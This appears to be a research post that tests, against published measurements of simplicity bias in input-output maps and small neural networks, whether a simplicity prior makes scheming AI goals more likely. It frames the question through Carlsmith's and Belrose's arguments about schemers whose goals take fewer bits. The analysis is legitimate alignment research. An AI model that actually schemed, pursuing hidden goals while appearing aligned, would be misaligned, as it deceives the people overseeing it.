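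Networks have something like this property. According to Belrose, they generalise because symmetries in the map from weights to functions allow many weight settings to give the same function. A function that needs few weights may leave many others free. But spare weights are not quite like ignored bits, because they are still connected to the rest of the network. To leave the function unchanged, they may have to be close to zero or feed into units that have no effect, and each such condition lowers the function's probability. The argument about fixed size therefore does not show whether the number of suitable settings halves with each extra bit of program length, and that question remains open.

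Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by using it to predict, wrongly, that training should prefer overfitting. A network that fits its training examples without learning the underlying rule can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. The overfitting network should therefore be simpler. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith objected that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function does not seem simple.

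Counting bits supports Carlsmith here. Suppose a 30-bit rule produces the yes-or-no labels of 1,000 training examples. A program that memorises the labels without using the rule needs about 1,000 bits. A program that applies the rule to the training inputs and outputs a constant elsewhere needs the 30 bits plus some way of recognising the training inputs. The plain rule easily beats both under a prior of 2^(-K), so the universal prior predicts that learners will generalise. But that networks generalise is only weak evidence about their rate, since rates well below one halving per bit also predict this. At a = 0.3 halvings per bit, for example, the prior still favours the rule over memorisation by about 290 bits.

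### Other priors networks might have

Belrose's alternative to program length is a bias towards low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Belrose notes that the neural network Gaussian process, a formula describing the function prior of very wide networks, favours such functions under weak assumptions.

A function can have a short program without being low-frequency. For any number of inputs, a one-line loop can compute the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. But changing any single input flips the output, so parity has the highest possible frequency, and a prior that favours low frequencies makes it improbable. Under such a prior, two functions with equally short programs could have very different probabilities, and no single exponent would convert bits of program length into odds. Belrose thinks the low-frequency bias "cuts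 against scheming", but left the argument for a later post. To apply the bias to scheming, one would need to know which frequencies a goal corresponds to, and this is far from clear in a model that plans towards goals.

Another candidate is a circuit prior, which favours functions that a small circuit can compute rather than functions with a short program. It accounts for running time, because a longer calculation needs a larger circuit. Using this prior would affect the saving ΔK as much as the rate. The extra computation that Hubinger expects of a schemer adds nothing to description length, but it would require a larger circuit, and that increase could exceed what the schemer saves on its goal. Belrose considers the circuit prior just as irrelevant to gradient descent as the Solomonoff prior, and doubts that the smallest circuits would be deceptive.

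Some researchers see a connection between deep learning and the universal prior. In the dialogue *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a participant named Lucius tries to derive the success of gradient descent from Solomonoff induction. He uses singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings give the same function, and says that the derivation needs assumptions and "a lot of hand waving". A footnote describes some version of the circuit prior as plausibly more correct than the prior over programs. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that networks succeed because training is a tractable search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. The post draws on studies that found algorithm-like structures inside trained networks, and it leaves the formal connection to future work.

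If these proposals are right, a rate close to one halving per bit might hold for networks after all. But the bits would be measured in whatever language the network's layout and training make natural, and the invariance theorem allows two goals to rank differently by length in that language than in Python or any other language people write in. Applying a = 1 to a schemer would require measuring its goal's length in the network's language, and neither proposal provides a way to do that.

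## Fitting a rate to a real input-output map

Levin's theorem gives a rate of one halving per bit on a universal machine. The rate for a real system has to be worked out from that system's inputs and outputs. An input-output map is any rule that turns each input into an output, such as the physics that folds a strand of RNA into a shape. If we draw inputs at random, the probability of an output is the share of inputs that lead to it. In 2018 Dingle and colleagues derived an upper limit on this probability and compared it with maps from biology, finance and computer graphics.

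### How the bound follows from a code

Suppose that a map f takes binary strings of length n as inputs and always finishes. The derivation then has three steps.

1. Run f on all 2^n inputs and list each output with its probability. Given f and n, a short loop does this, however long the list turns out to be.
2. Give each output a codeword by the Shannon–Fano–Elias method. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per output, each as long as that output's probability. The codeword consists of the first binary digits of the segment's midpoint. About 1 − log2 P(x) digits are enough to keep the codewords distinct, and no codeword is then the beginning of another.
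3. Join the loop to the codeword for x. Together they print x, so K(x|f,n) ≤ 1 − log2 P(x) + O(1), where the O(1) term covers the loop and the decoding.

Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1)).

For example, suppose a map has eight inputs, of which four lead to A, two to B, one to C and one to D. A's segment runs from 0 to 1/2. Its midpoint, 1/4, is 0.01 in binary, so A gets the codeword 01. B gets 101, C gets 1101 and D gets 1111. Each halving of the probability adds one digit to the codeword.

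This is easier than Levin's proof because every input finishes, so the list is complete. But, unlike Levin's theorem, it gives no lower limit.

### Replacing K with something measurable

K(x|f,n) depends on the details of the map. Dingle and colleagues remove this dependence with two standard inequalities:

K(x|f,n) ≤ K(x) + O(1) and K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1).

If f and n take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output does, K(x|f,n) and K(x) are nearly equal. Since nobody can compute K, they then substitute a complexity proxy, written K̃, and let two constants absorb the mismatch:

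P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

This is the simplicity-bias bound. Dingle and colleagues call it an ansatz, a form they assume and then test. In the derivation, the rate is exactly one halving per bit of K(x|f,n), and the exponent a appears only when the proxy replaces K.

They expect the bound to hold under five conditions, which they think many real maps meet.

- The map is simple, so that K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for a typical output.
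- There are many more inputs than outputs, so some outputs can collect far more inputs than others.
- There are many outputs. For RNA strands of about 10 letters, the pattern was much less clear than for strands of 55.
- The map is nonlinear, because a linear map can't favour any output.
- Few outputs merely look random. A short program prints the digits of pi, for example, but a compressor cannot shorten them.

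Their proxy is a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity. They average the Lempel-Ziv counts for the string read forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For a string of all zeros or all ones, the complexity is set equal to that logarithm.

To estimate a, they use the number of possible outputs, N_O. They expect the bound to fall to about 1/N_O, the average probability of an output, when complexity reaches its maximum. With b = 0 this gives

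a ≈ log2(N_O) / (largest value of K̃).

The default value of b is 0, though a small sample of outputs can usually give a better estimate. Changing b moves the line up or down in a plot of log probability against complexity without changing its slope, so b cancels out of the odds between two outputs that both lie on the line.

The formula for a uses only the number of outputs and the highest score that the compressor gives any of them, with no measured probabilities. The slopes that Dingle and colleagues report for their main examples are therefore predictions, which they then compare with the data.

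### The published exponents

The 2018 exponents all use the Lempel-Ziv proxy just described.

| Map | What the output string records | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding, 55 letters | which letters bond, in 110 bits | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Equations for a circadian clock | whether a concentration rises or falls, in 50 bits | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Financial trading model | whether a price is above or below its equilibrium, in 40 bits | 0.60 | −4.38 |
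| L-systems, rules that draw plant-like shapes | the path along the branches | 0.13 | 2.41 |

The predicted line matched the upper edge of the data well in all four cases, so the exponent a is well below one for these maps. At a = 0.32, it takes about three proxy bits to halve the probability. Dingle and colleagues claim only that a is typically within an order of magnitude of 1, which allows anything from 0.1 to 10. These four values are low partly for reasons unrelated to the maps.

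**The compressor overstates complexity on short strings.** In the trading model all 2^40 output strings are possible, so log2(N_O) is 40. An exponent of 0.60 implies that the compressor's highest score was about 67 bits, but a program can print any 40-bit string in full using 40 bits plus a small overhead. This overestimate accounts for the whole difference between 0.60 and 1 here.

**The outputs fill only part of the string space.** Strands of 55 letters can fold into roughly 10^13 structures, so about 43 bits are enough to number them all. But Dingle and colleagues write each structure as a string of 110 bits, and the compressor has no information about which strings are possible structures. The exponent of 0.32 implies a highest score of about 135 bits, which is more than the length of the string. The exponent is the product of 43/110 (0.39), which accounts for the unused strings, and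 110/135 (0.81), which accounts for the compressor's overstatement.

A map's actual bias towards simple outputs may also be weaker than the theory allows. We have to correct for the other two effects before we can detect this.

### Rescaling the proxy

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, used a proxy that makes this correction. If C(x) is the original Lempel-Ziv score, the rescaled proxy is

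K̃(x) = log2(N_O) × (C(x) − min C) / (max C − min C).

It runs from 0 for the simplest output to log2(N_O) for the most complex, so putting its largest value into the formula for a gives exactly 1 for every map.

Rescaling the proxy changes the exponent a great deal but the odds very little. In the trading model, two outputs that differ by 10 bits on the original proxy differ by about 6.5 bits on the rescaled one. The original proxy, with a = 0.60, gives odds of 64:1, and the rescaled proxy, with a = 1, gives about 90:1. The odds still differ because rescaling also subtracts the lowest score.

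Later studies tested a = 1 on the rescaled proxy. Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022), in *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, took about 36,000 economic, health and energy series from the World Bank and turned 15 years of each into a 15-bit string. With a = 1 and b = 0, the line followed the upper edge of the data closely when the bits recorded whether each value was above the series average. When the bits recorded rises and falls, a cluster of strings lay above the line. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, predicted the probabilities of 17 coarse RNA shapes directly as 2^(−K̃), and the predictions correlated at 0.74 with the true values. They warn that such predictions vary considerably in accuracy and that some are quite poor.

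### Maps with weaker bias

Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) fitted slopes to measured probabilities in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*. One example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x). They drew μ and the starting value at random a million times, discarded the first 50 steps, and recorded whether each of the next 25 values was at least 0.5. They report slopes for the base-10 logarithm of probability, so we multiply by 3.32 to get halvings per bit. The rescaled proxy predicts a = 1 in every row.

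| Map and range of its parameter | Fitted a |
|---|---|
| Logistic, μ from 0 to 4 | 0.60 |
| Logistic, μ from 3 to 4 | 0.56 |
| Logistic, μ from 3.57 to 4 | 0.13 |
| Logistic, μ fixed at 4 | −0.07 |
| Gauss map | 0.43 |
| Sine map | 0.56 |

The paper says the predicted line agrees remarkably well with the data for the full range of μ, even though the fitted slope is 0.60. Sampling explains some of the difference between the fitted and predicted slopes. In a million draws, the lowest frequency that can appear is one in a million, or about 2^(−20), while the predicted line falls to 2^(−25) for the most complex strings. Any string with a probability well below 2^(−20) that turns up at all will therefore appear too high on the plot, which flattens the fitted slope.

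But sampling does not explain the drop from 0.60 to about zero within the logistic map, where the string length, the compressor and the number of draws stay the same. At μ = 4, almost every starting value leads to chaos, and all strings are about equally probable. The average complexity of the sampled strings rises from 3.4 bits for the full range to 16.4 bits at μ = 4, close to the 16.2 bits for purely random strings.

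The related Bernoulli map shows why the bias disappears. It doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves the digits one place to the left, so the recorded string is a stretch of the starting value's binary digits. Random starting values therefore give random strings. Simplicity bias requires a map that loses information, so that many complicated inputs end up at the same simple output.

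None of this violates the upper limit. When the slope is shallow, simple outputs are less probable than the limit allows, while complex outputs stay as improbable as before.

The RNA value of 0.32 does not carry over to Carlsmith's pointers, because two of the three effects belong to the proxy. If a model has 2^50 possible goals and the longest pointer takes 50 bits, the formula for a gives 50/50, or 1. There are no unused strings and no overstatement to correct. An exponent below one for pointers would have to come from a bias that is actually weaker, and we can't determine that from the number of goals.

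### Why the line gives no odds for a particular pair

The exponent describes the upper edge of a cloud of points. Individual outputs can lie far below that edge, including some of the simplest.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis compare two RNA structures of 15 letters. Both are symmetric and have a complexity of 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other, a gap of nine bits. The improbable structure has several isolated bonds, which are hard for RNA to form. A string of zeros followed by equally many ones is also very simple, but it is improbable for a finite state transducer, a machine that reads one symbol at a time, writes one symbol and moves between a few internal states. The machine has too little memory to do the counting needed to switch at the halfway point.

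Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, report such outputs in essentially every map studied for simplicity bias. The outputs occur even where researchers ran every possible input, so sampling error does not explain them. A compressor that misses patterns does not explain them either, since overestimating a string's complexity would put its point above the line.

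They identify several causes. Some maps favour ones over zeros, or favour strings that rarely switch between the two. The compressor's complexity estimate doesn't reflect the first preference and reflects little of the second. An output made of independent parts behaves like a series of biased coin tosses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the probability of twenty heads is 0.12 and that of twenty tails is 10^(−20), although the two strings are equally simple. A proxy with too few distinct values also contributes, because it gives the same value to outputs whose true complexities differ.

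Suppose that the line predicts a gap of a × ΔK bits between two outputs, and that the simpler one lies s bits below the line and the other c bits below it. The odds in bits are then

a × ΔK − s + c.

In the circadian-clock map, most outputs from random inputs had probabilities within one or two orders of magnitude (about 3 to 7 bits) of the line. At a = 0.31, a description 10 proxy bits shorter raises the predicted odds by only 3.1 bits, so the scatter can easily reverse the prediction of which output is more likely. The difference has to reach about 21 proxy bits before the line drops by two orders of magnitude.

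Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how often the simpler of two outputs is more probable. They drew 10,000 pairs from each of four maps, predicted that the simpler output would be more probable, and guessed at random when the complexities were equal. They drew the pairs either by feeding in random inputs, which favours probable outputs, or by picking uniformly from the list of outputs.

| Map | Correct, random inputs | Correct, even picks from the list |
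|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures in the last column are probably too high for every map except the transducer, the only one sampled thoroughly enough to give a nearly complete list of outputs. Someone who compares the goal of making paperclips with the goal of being honest chooses both for their content rather than drawing them from a network's prior. This is more like picking outputs from the list than feeding in random inputs, so 63% may be the better guide to how often the simpler of two goals is the more likely one.

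### A lower limit from the inputs

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis found that the distance below the line depends on how simple the inputs are. Any input p can be described by giving its output x and then p's position among all the inputs that lead to x. There are P(x) × 2^n such inputs, so the position takes n + log2 P(x) bits, and

K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + n + log2 P(x) + O(1).

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the output's probability:

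P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x|f,n) − [n − K(p|f,n)] + O(1)).

The term in square brackets is the randomness deficit, the number of bits by which p can be compressed. It is close to zero for a typical input, so the lower and upper limits then agree up to a constant. An output can lie Δ bits below the upper limit only if every input that produces it can be compressed by about Δ bits or more.

In the example of the two RNA structures, the most complex input that produces the improbable structure has 8.6 bits of complexity, compared with 21.4 for the probable one. The difference of 12.8 bits overestimates the nine-bit gap in probability but correctly predicts which structure is less probable. Accounting for input complexity also reduced the scatter for the transducer. It helped less for a perceptron, a one-layer neural network, where the map's inputs were the network's weights.

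Few inputs are very compressible, so the outputs at least Δ bits below the line have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1+O(1)). For seven bits this is one in 64 if we ignore the constant, but the constant matters. In their supplement, Dingle and colleagues average the ratio between the upper limit and the actual probability over random inputs, and typically find a value between 10 and 100. An output that comes from a random input is therefore probably within several bits of the line, but an output that someone chose for another reason may be much further below it. To use the lower limit for a schemer, one would need to know how compressible the weight settings that produce each goal are.

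### A version with something already known

The saving on a schemer's goal is conditional, because the model already has a world model. Dingle and colleagues mention in their 2024 paper that there is a conditional version of the bound. We can get its form by repeating the derivation with an extra piece of information y. Suppose that y determines which inputs we draw from. The loop lists the outputs of those inputs only, and the code then gives

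P(x|y) ≤ 2^(−K(x|y,f,n) + O(1)), or with a proxy, P(x|y) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x|y) − b).

One way to estimate K̃(x|y) is to compress y alone, then y followed by x, and subtract the first compressed length from the second. To measure the rate *a* for goals in this way, a researcher would have to hold fixed the part of a network that contains the world model, draw the remaining weights at random, and record which goals result. The researcher would also need a proxy for the length of a goal given that world model, which a compressor for binary strings doesn't provide.

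### Whether the bound is trivially true

Carlsmith worries that this kind of result may hold for any probability distribution, since every distribution has a matching code that gives its probable items short descriptions. He also notes that the measurements use practical measures such as Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The worry is justified for the first upper bound in the derivation. P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1)) holds for every map f, however arbitrary, because f determines all the probabilities and K(x|f,n) doesn't count the bits needed to describe f. The bound becomes informative only when K(x) replaces K(x|f,n), which requires a simple map. If f takes few bits to describe, a codeword based on its probabilities is also a short description of x in an ordinary language not adjusted to fit f.

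This claim fails for a map that Dingle and colleagues constructed. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix at random with 1 and −1, multiplied it by an input vector of 32 zeros and ones, and replaced each entry of the product with 1 if it was at least zero and with 0 otherwise. The map was strongly biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs. But an output's probability had no correlation with its Lempel-Ziv complexity. A random matrix of this size takes 1,024 bits to describe, far more than the 32 bits in an output, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are probable.

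Dingle and colleagues then made the matrix simpler by filling in only its first row at random and shifting that row one place further for each new row. Across 25,000 such 20 × 20 matrices, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple. They say there is still no general theory of this transition.

The problem with the random matrix's outputs could also apply to goals inside a trained model. The world model takes far more bits to describe than a pointer does. If the world model is part of the map from weights to goals, that map is complex, and we have no reason to expect goals with short descriptions in ordinary language to be more probable. Measuring a goal's description length given the world model avoids this problem, as long as the measure is not based on how often training produces each goal.

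## Measured priors of neural networks

Researchers can measure the function prior P(f) the same way as the output probabilities of other input-output maps. They draw the weights many times and count how often each function results. This works only when the same functions turn up repeatedly, so the direct counts come from very small networks.

### Counting the functions of seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the functions of a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write any function as a string of 128 bits, its truth table. There are 2^128 such functions, about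 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

They drew the weights up to 10^10 times, from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, and ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the number of draws allowed, and the choice of weight distribution barely changed the curve of frequency against rank. All the frequent functions had truth tables with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also fell with complexity under other measures, such as the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function, or how often the output changes when one input changes.

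As with the logistic map, functions that appear only once in a sample look more probable than they are, so Valle Pérez and colleagues omit them from most of their plots of probability against complexity.

They draw the simplicity-bias bound over their data without stating the a and b they used. Dingle and colleagues' formula for a needs only the number of outputs and the largest complexity score. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a largest Lempel-Ziv score of 179 among 10^8 random strings of 128 bits, which gives a ≈ 128/179 ≈ 0.7. The two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", have a score of 7, so with b = 0 the bound limits each to a probability of about 3%. As in the trading model, a is below one only because the compressor overstates complexity.

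The evidence that the network really has such a rate comes from the ranked frequencies.

### Zipf's law as a conversion rate

The ranked frequencies follow Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often different words occur in a language. If r is a function's rank and N is the number of possible functions, then

P = 1 / (r × ln N).

Here N is 2^128, so ln N is about 89. The most probable function should have a probability of about 1.1%, the second half of that, and the tenth a tenth of it. Nobody adjusted any number in this formula to make it fit. Taking logarithms gives

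log2 P = −log2 r − 6.5.

Writing down a function's place r in the list takes roughly log2 r bits. If we use this number of bits as the measure of complexity, each extra bit halves the probability, so a = 1.

This measure is partly circular, because the probabilities determine the order of the list. The slope is still informative, since a network that gave every function the same probability would have a slope of zero. We could convert rank to description length if the list ran strictly from simple to complex. About 2^K functions have descriptions of K bits or fewer, so a function with complexity K would then have a rank of about 2^K, and Zipf's law would give P ≈ 2^(-K)/89. The Lempel-Ziv plots show that this ordering holds roughly but not for every function.

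The most probable functions provide a sensitive test of the slope. If probability fell with rank r as 1/r^0.9 over all 2^128 functions, the many improbable functions would take up so much of the total that the most probable one would have a probability of only about 0.0014%. Valle Pérez and colleagues would have noticed a discrepancy of that size. This test assumes that one law holds for the whole list, which nobody can check by counting. Zipf's law puts functions with a probability of 10^(-10) at a rank of about 10^8, so 10^10 draws reveal only the first hundred million or so of the 3 × 10^38 functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude by extending the fitted curve, but their counts cover about eight.

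They also looked for the same bias in a larger network, using 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They drew 250 random parameter settings of a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and each setting assigned a yes-or-no label to every photograph. With 2^1000 possible labellings, none is likely to appear twice, so they calculated the probabilities from the neural network Gaussian process, the formula for very wide networks. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a nearby input with a different output. Labellings with a lower ratio were more probable, and the correlation was strong.

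This is evidence of a bias but not of any particular exponent, because the critical sample ratio is not a number of bits. The calculated probabilities are also approximate. Two ways of evaluating the formula for 1,000 inputs gave log probabilities that differed by up to about 10%. For a labelling with a probability of 2^(-500), a 10% error in the log probability is 50 bits, which is as large as Carlsmith's limit on the total number of bits a schemer's goal could save.

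### The bias towards lopsided functions

Some of the bias towards simple functions is a bias towards functions that give nearly every input the same output. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a perceptron, a single unit like the one in the two-weight example. Entropy here measures how evenly a function's outputs are split between 0 and 1. It is zero when all the outputs are the same and highest when half are 1.

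Let t be the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1. With n inputs, their theorem gives

P(t) = 2^(-n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The theorem requires only that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of weights unchanged. To see why it holds, suppose we choose the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. The 2^n ways to choose the signs are equally likely, and for any given sizes, each gives a different value of t. Every value of t is therefore equally likely.

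The two-weight unit shows how this favours lopsided functions. The four possible values of t each have a probability of 1/4. Only "always 0" has t = 0, so its probability is 1/4. The two functions with t = 2 copy one of the inputs, and each has a probability of 1/8. The average probability of a function with a given t is 2^(-n) divided by the number of functions that have that t. For seven inputs, "always 0" has a probability of 1/128, while the seven functions with t = 1 average 1/896 each. Far more functions have middling values of t, so their average probability is far lower.

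We can read this as a conversion rate between description length and probability. To specify one of the perceptron's functions, one can first state t, which takes n bits, and then pick out the function from the M functions with the same t, which takes log2 M more bits. The average probability of these M functions is exactly 2^(-(n + log2 M)), so each bit of this two-part code halves it. This result is proved rather than fitted to data, and it shows that the bias exists, whereas the bound from algorithmic information theory shows only that any bias a simple map has must favour simple outputs.

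The prior also favours simpler functions among those with the same entropy. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues compared functions of a seven-input perceptron that share the same t (the number of inputs mapped to 1), either 47 or 64. Within each group, probabilities varied widely, and the more probable functions tended to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity. One of the simpler functions with t = 64 copies the last input, so its truth table is 010101... This bias was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for normally distributed weights, whereas the probability of each t was the same for both.

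They also found that adding a threshold to the perceptron strengthens the preference for lopsided functions. For infinitely wide networks, they proved that every extra ReLU layer strengthens it further.

A rate measured on truth tables therefore combines a bias towards lopsided functions with a bias among functions with equal t, and only the second seems relevant to goals. "Always 0" is probable because few functions are as lopsided, but two goals for an AI, such as making paperclips and being honest, do not obviously differ in lopsidedness. Any preference for the simpler goal would have to resemble the second bias, which varies with the weight distribution.

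### Adding up functions of equal complexity

The probabilities of individual functions are hard to measure because most are so small. The complexity distribution P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, is easier to measure because we can estimate it from a sample even if no function appears twice.

About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(-aK − b), their total is

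P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(-aK) = 2^((1 − a)K).

At a = 1, the number of functions grows with K exactly as fast as the probability of each one falls, so P(K) is flat. If a is below 1, the number of functions grows faster than their probabilities fall, so complex functions have most of the total probability, while simple functions have most of it if a is above 1. The table below compares the total probability at K = 128 with that at K = 0.

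| Exponent a | P(K) at 128 bits, relative to 0 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | equal |
| 0.9 | 7,000 times higher |
| 0.65 | 3 × 10^13 times higher |
| 0 | 3 × 10^38 times higher |

A small departure from a = 1 makes P(K) vary greatly with K. If P(K) changed by a factor of 1,000 over the whole range of K, a would still be within 0.08 of 1.

The count of 2^K functions holds for an ideal measure of complexity. But Lempel-Ziv scores run up to 179, and the number of functions less than doubles with each unit of score. A flat P(K) on this proxy therefore corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7 per Lempel-Ziv unit, or 1 per rescaled bit. The rest of this section gives exponents per rescaled bit.

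### Networks with a weaker bias

Changing the width of the weight distribution hardly affects the bias of networks with ReLU units, so it is hard to use them to test the effect of a different exponent. Mingard, Rees and colleagues instead used tanh units, which map any number into the range from −1 to 1. Their network had the same seven inputs but ten layers of 40 units. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, the weight spread, from 1 to 8, taking 10^8 draws for each setting.

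A large spread weakens the bias because it makes the network chaotic. When the weights are large, a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the network's internal values for them are unrelated. In the limit of infinite width, depth and spread, the output for each input is like a separate coin toss, and all 2^128 functions are equally probable. When the spread is small, differences shrink from layer to layer until the final unit receives nearly the same values for every input.

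At a spread of 1, P(K) was nearly flat, and the ranked probabilities closely matched those of the ReLU network and Zipf's law. In the preprint, Mingard and colleagues describe the bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) write that it "exactly counteracts" that growth. The nearly flat curve supports an exponent close to one but not exactly one.

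At a spread of 8, most of the probability lay with complex functions, but the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times (83 bits) more probable than the average function, which has a probability of 2^(-128).

| Weight spread | Simplest functions against the average | In bits | P(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 × 10^36 times as probable, by Zipf's law | 122 | nearly flat |
| 8 | about 10^25 times as probable | 83 | rises steeply |
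| Fully chaotic limit | equally probable | 0 | same as for random truth tables |

Nearly all functions are complex, so the average function can represent a typical complex one, whose description is about 128 bits long. Dividing 83 by 128 gives a rough exponent of 0.65 for the network with a spread of 8.

The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation, because the simplest functions would have a probability of about 2^(-45), too low for them to appear in 10^8 draws. Mingard and colleagues extended P(K) down to the simplest functions with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They then divided the total at each value of K by the estimated number of functions there, an approximation they call rather crude. In a smaller network with five inputs, which has 2^32 possible functions, the constant functions did appear at a spread of 8, and P(K) rose exponentially, as the extrapolation assumes.

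### Why networks that generalise need a rate near one

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on half of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other half. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for target functions of varying complexity. When the target was simple, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors on the test inputs than networks with a spread of 8. The networks with a spread of 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 learned functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Picking a function at random from the 2^64 that fit the training data did no better than guessing, whatever the target.

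So a network can favour the simplest functions by a factor of 10^25 and still fail to find them. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that there are N possible inputs and that m of them have known labels. Suppose also that training picks a function that fits the labels with a probability proportional to its prior. Then 2^(N − m) functions fit, and nearly all of them have complexity close to N, so their combined weight is about 2^((1 − a)N − m). The true rule, if it takes k bits to describe, has a weight of 2^(-ak). It outweighs the others when

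a × k < m − (1 − a) × N.

With N = 128 and m = 64, the network can find rules of up to about 64 bits if the exponent is 1, and up to about 30 bits if it is 0.65. At 0.5 the limit is zero, so the network can't find even the simplest rule.

The required exponent, a, rises as the labelled inputs become a smaller share of the total. Even for the simplest rule, the number of labelled inputs, m, must be larger than (1 − a) × N, where N is the number of possible inputs. If 1,000 of 10,000 possible inputs have labels, a must be above 0.9.

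At a = 0.3, with labels for 1,000 of 10,000 possible inputs, the functions that fit the labels without following a 30-bit rule together outweigh the rule by about 6,000 bits. The earlier comparison ignored the number of these functions. The rule's advantage of about 290 bits was over a single program that memorises the labels, so it does not show that a low exponent is compatible with generalisation. A network that reliably learns simple rules from a small share of the possible inputs must therefore have either an exponent close to one or some other restriction on the complex functions it can find.

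A restriction of that kind is plausible for large models. The calculation assumes that the network can compute all 2^N functions, but a language model has far more possible inputs than weights, so it can compute only a tiny fraction of those functions. If the functions it can't compute are mostly complex, a lower exponent might be enough.

Generalisation also depends on the total drop in probability between the true rule and the mass of complex functions, so it is weak evidence about the slope at any particular point. Probability could fall slowly over the first 50 bits and faster afterwards, and the network would still generalise. A schemer's goal and a non-schemer's goal differ by perhaps a few dozen bits, and the slope over that range might differ from the average. In the seven-input network with a spread of 1, the flat P(K) suggests that the average slope is close to one throughout, but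 no such measurement exists for large models.

Mingard and colleagues also tried to strengthen the bias but could not do so by much. They point out that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find. In these experiments, a rate of one is therefore both necessary for good generalisation and close to an upper limit.

### Equally simple functions with very different probabilities

A flat P(K) fixes only the average probability of the functions at each level of complexity. In the five-input system, Mingard and colleagues considered two functions whose truth tables each repeat a four-digit pattern eight times. One repeats 0011 and so copies one of the inputs. The other repeats 1001 and so outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. Both have short descriptions, but the function that repeats 1001 never appeared in 10^8 random draws. If the probabilities of the 2^32 functions follow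 Zipf's law, it ranks below about the four-millionth. The probabilities of functions in networks therefore scatter below the bound, as they do in other input-output maps.

Whether two binary inputs are equal is a parity question, since changing either input flips the answer. Networks with ReLU or tanh units have difficulty with parity functions, which is consistent with Belrose's view that they are biased towards low frequencies. Networks trained on the parity of all the inputs could even do worse than guessing on the test inputs.

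### Depth and other architectures

The measured exponent depends on the architecture as well as the weight spread. In the seven-input ReLU network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, probably because the network could then compute more of them. Adding further layers shifted the distribution towards simpler functions. With tanh units and a large weight spread, extra layers shift it towards more complex functions, because they push the network further into the chaotic regime.

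Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* uses an exactly solvable model to show how depth can raise the exponent from zero to one. Each node computes a Boolean function, chosen uniformly at random, of all k nodes in the layer below. In Fink's example, your mood is a random function of the moods of Alice and Bob, and each of their moods is a random function of the moods of Carol and Dan. Your mood is therefore one of 16 possible functions of Carol's and Dan's moods. The table gives the probability of each individual function as the number of intermediate layers grows.

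| Extra layers | "Always happy" | "Happy if both are" | "Copy Carol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The constant functions gain because constancy is irreversible. Once all the nodes in one layer are constant, every later layer is constant too.

Fink measures a function's information content with a two-part code like the one in the perceptron example, which gives the number of 1s in the truth table and then identifies the function among those with that many 1s. With no extra layers, the logarithm of probability does not change with information content, so a = 0. As depth increases, the slope for all but the constant functions approaches one halving of probability per bit. Around a depth of 2^k layers, the two constant functions start to account for nearly all the probability. The exponent in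 this machine therefore depends on depth.

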